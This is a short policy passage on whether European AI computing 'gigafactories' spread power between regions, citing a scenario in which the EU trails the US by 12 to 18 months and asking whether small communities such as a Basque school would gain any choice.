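Large computing centres in Europe could help spread power more evenly between regions. In Özcan and colleagues' scenario about dominant companies, the EU builds several of these "gigafactories" but still trails the US by 12 to 18 months, partly because of slow permits and disputes between member states. That lag may not matter much to a community that wants AI in its own language and under its own rules. But if large companies and ministries took all the capacity, the centres would make Europe less dependent on the US without giving a Basque school or a small-town hospital any more choice.
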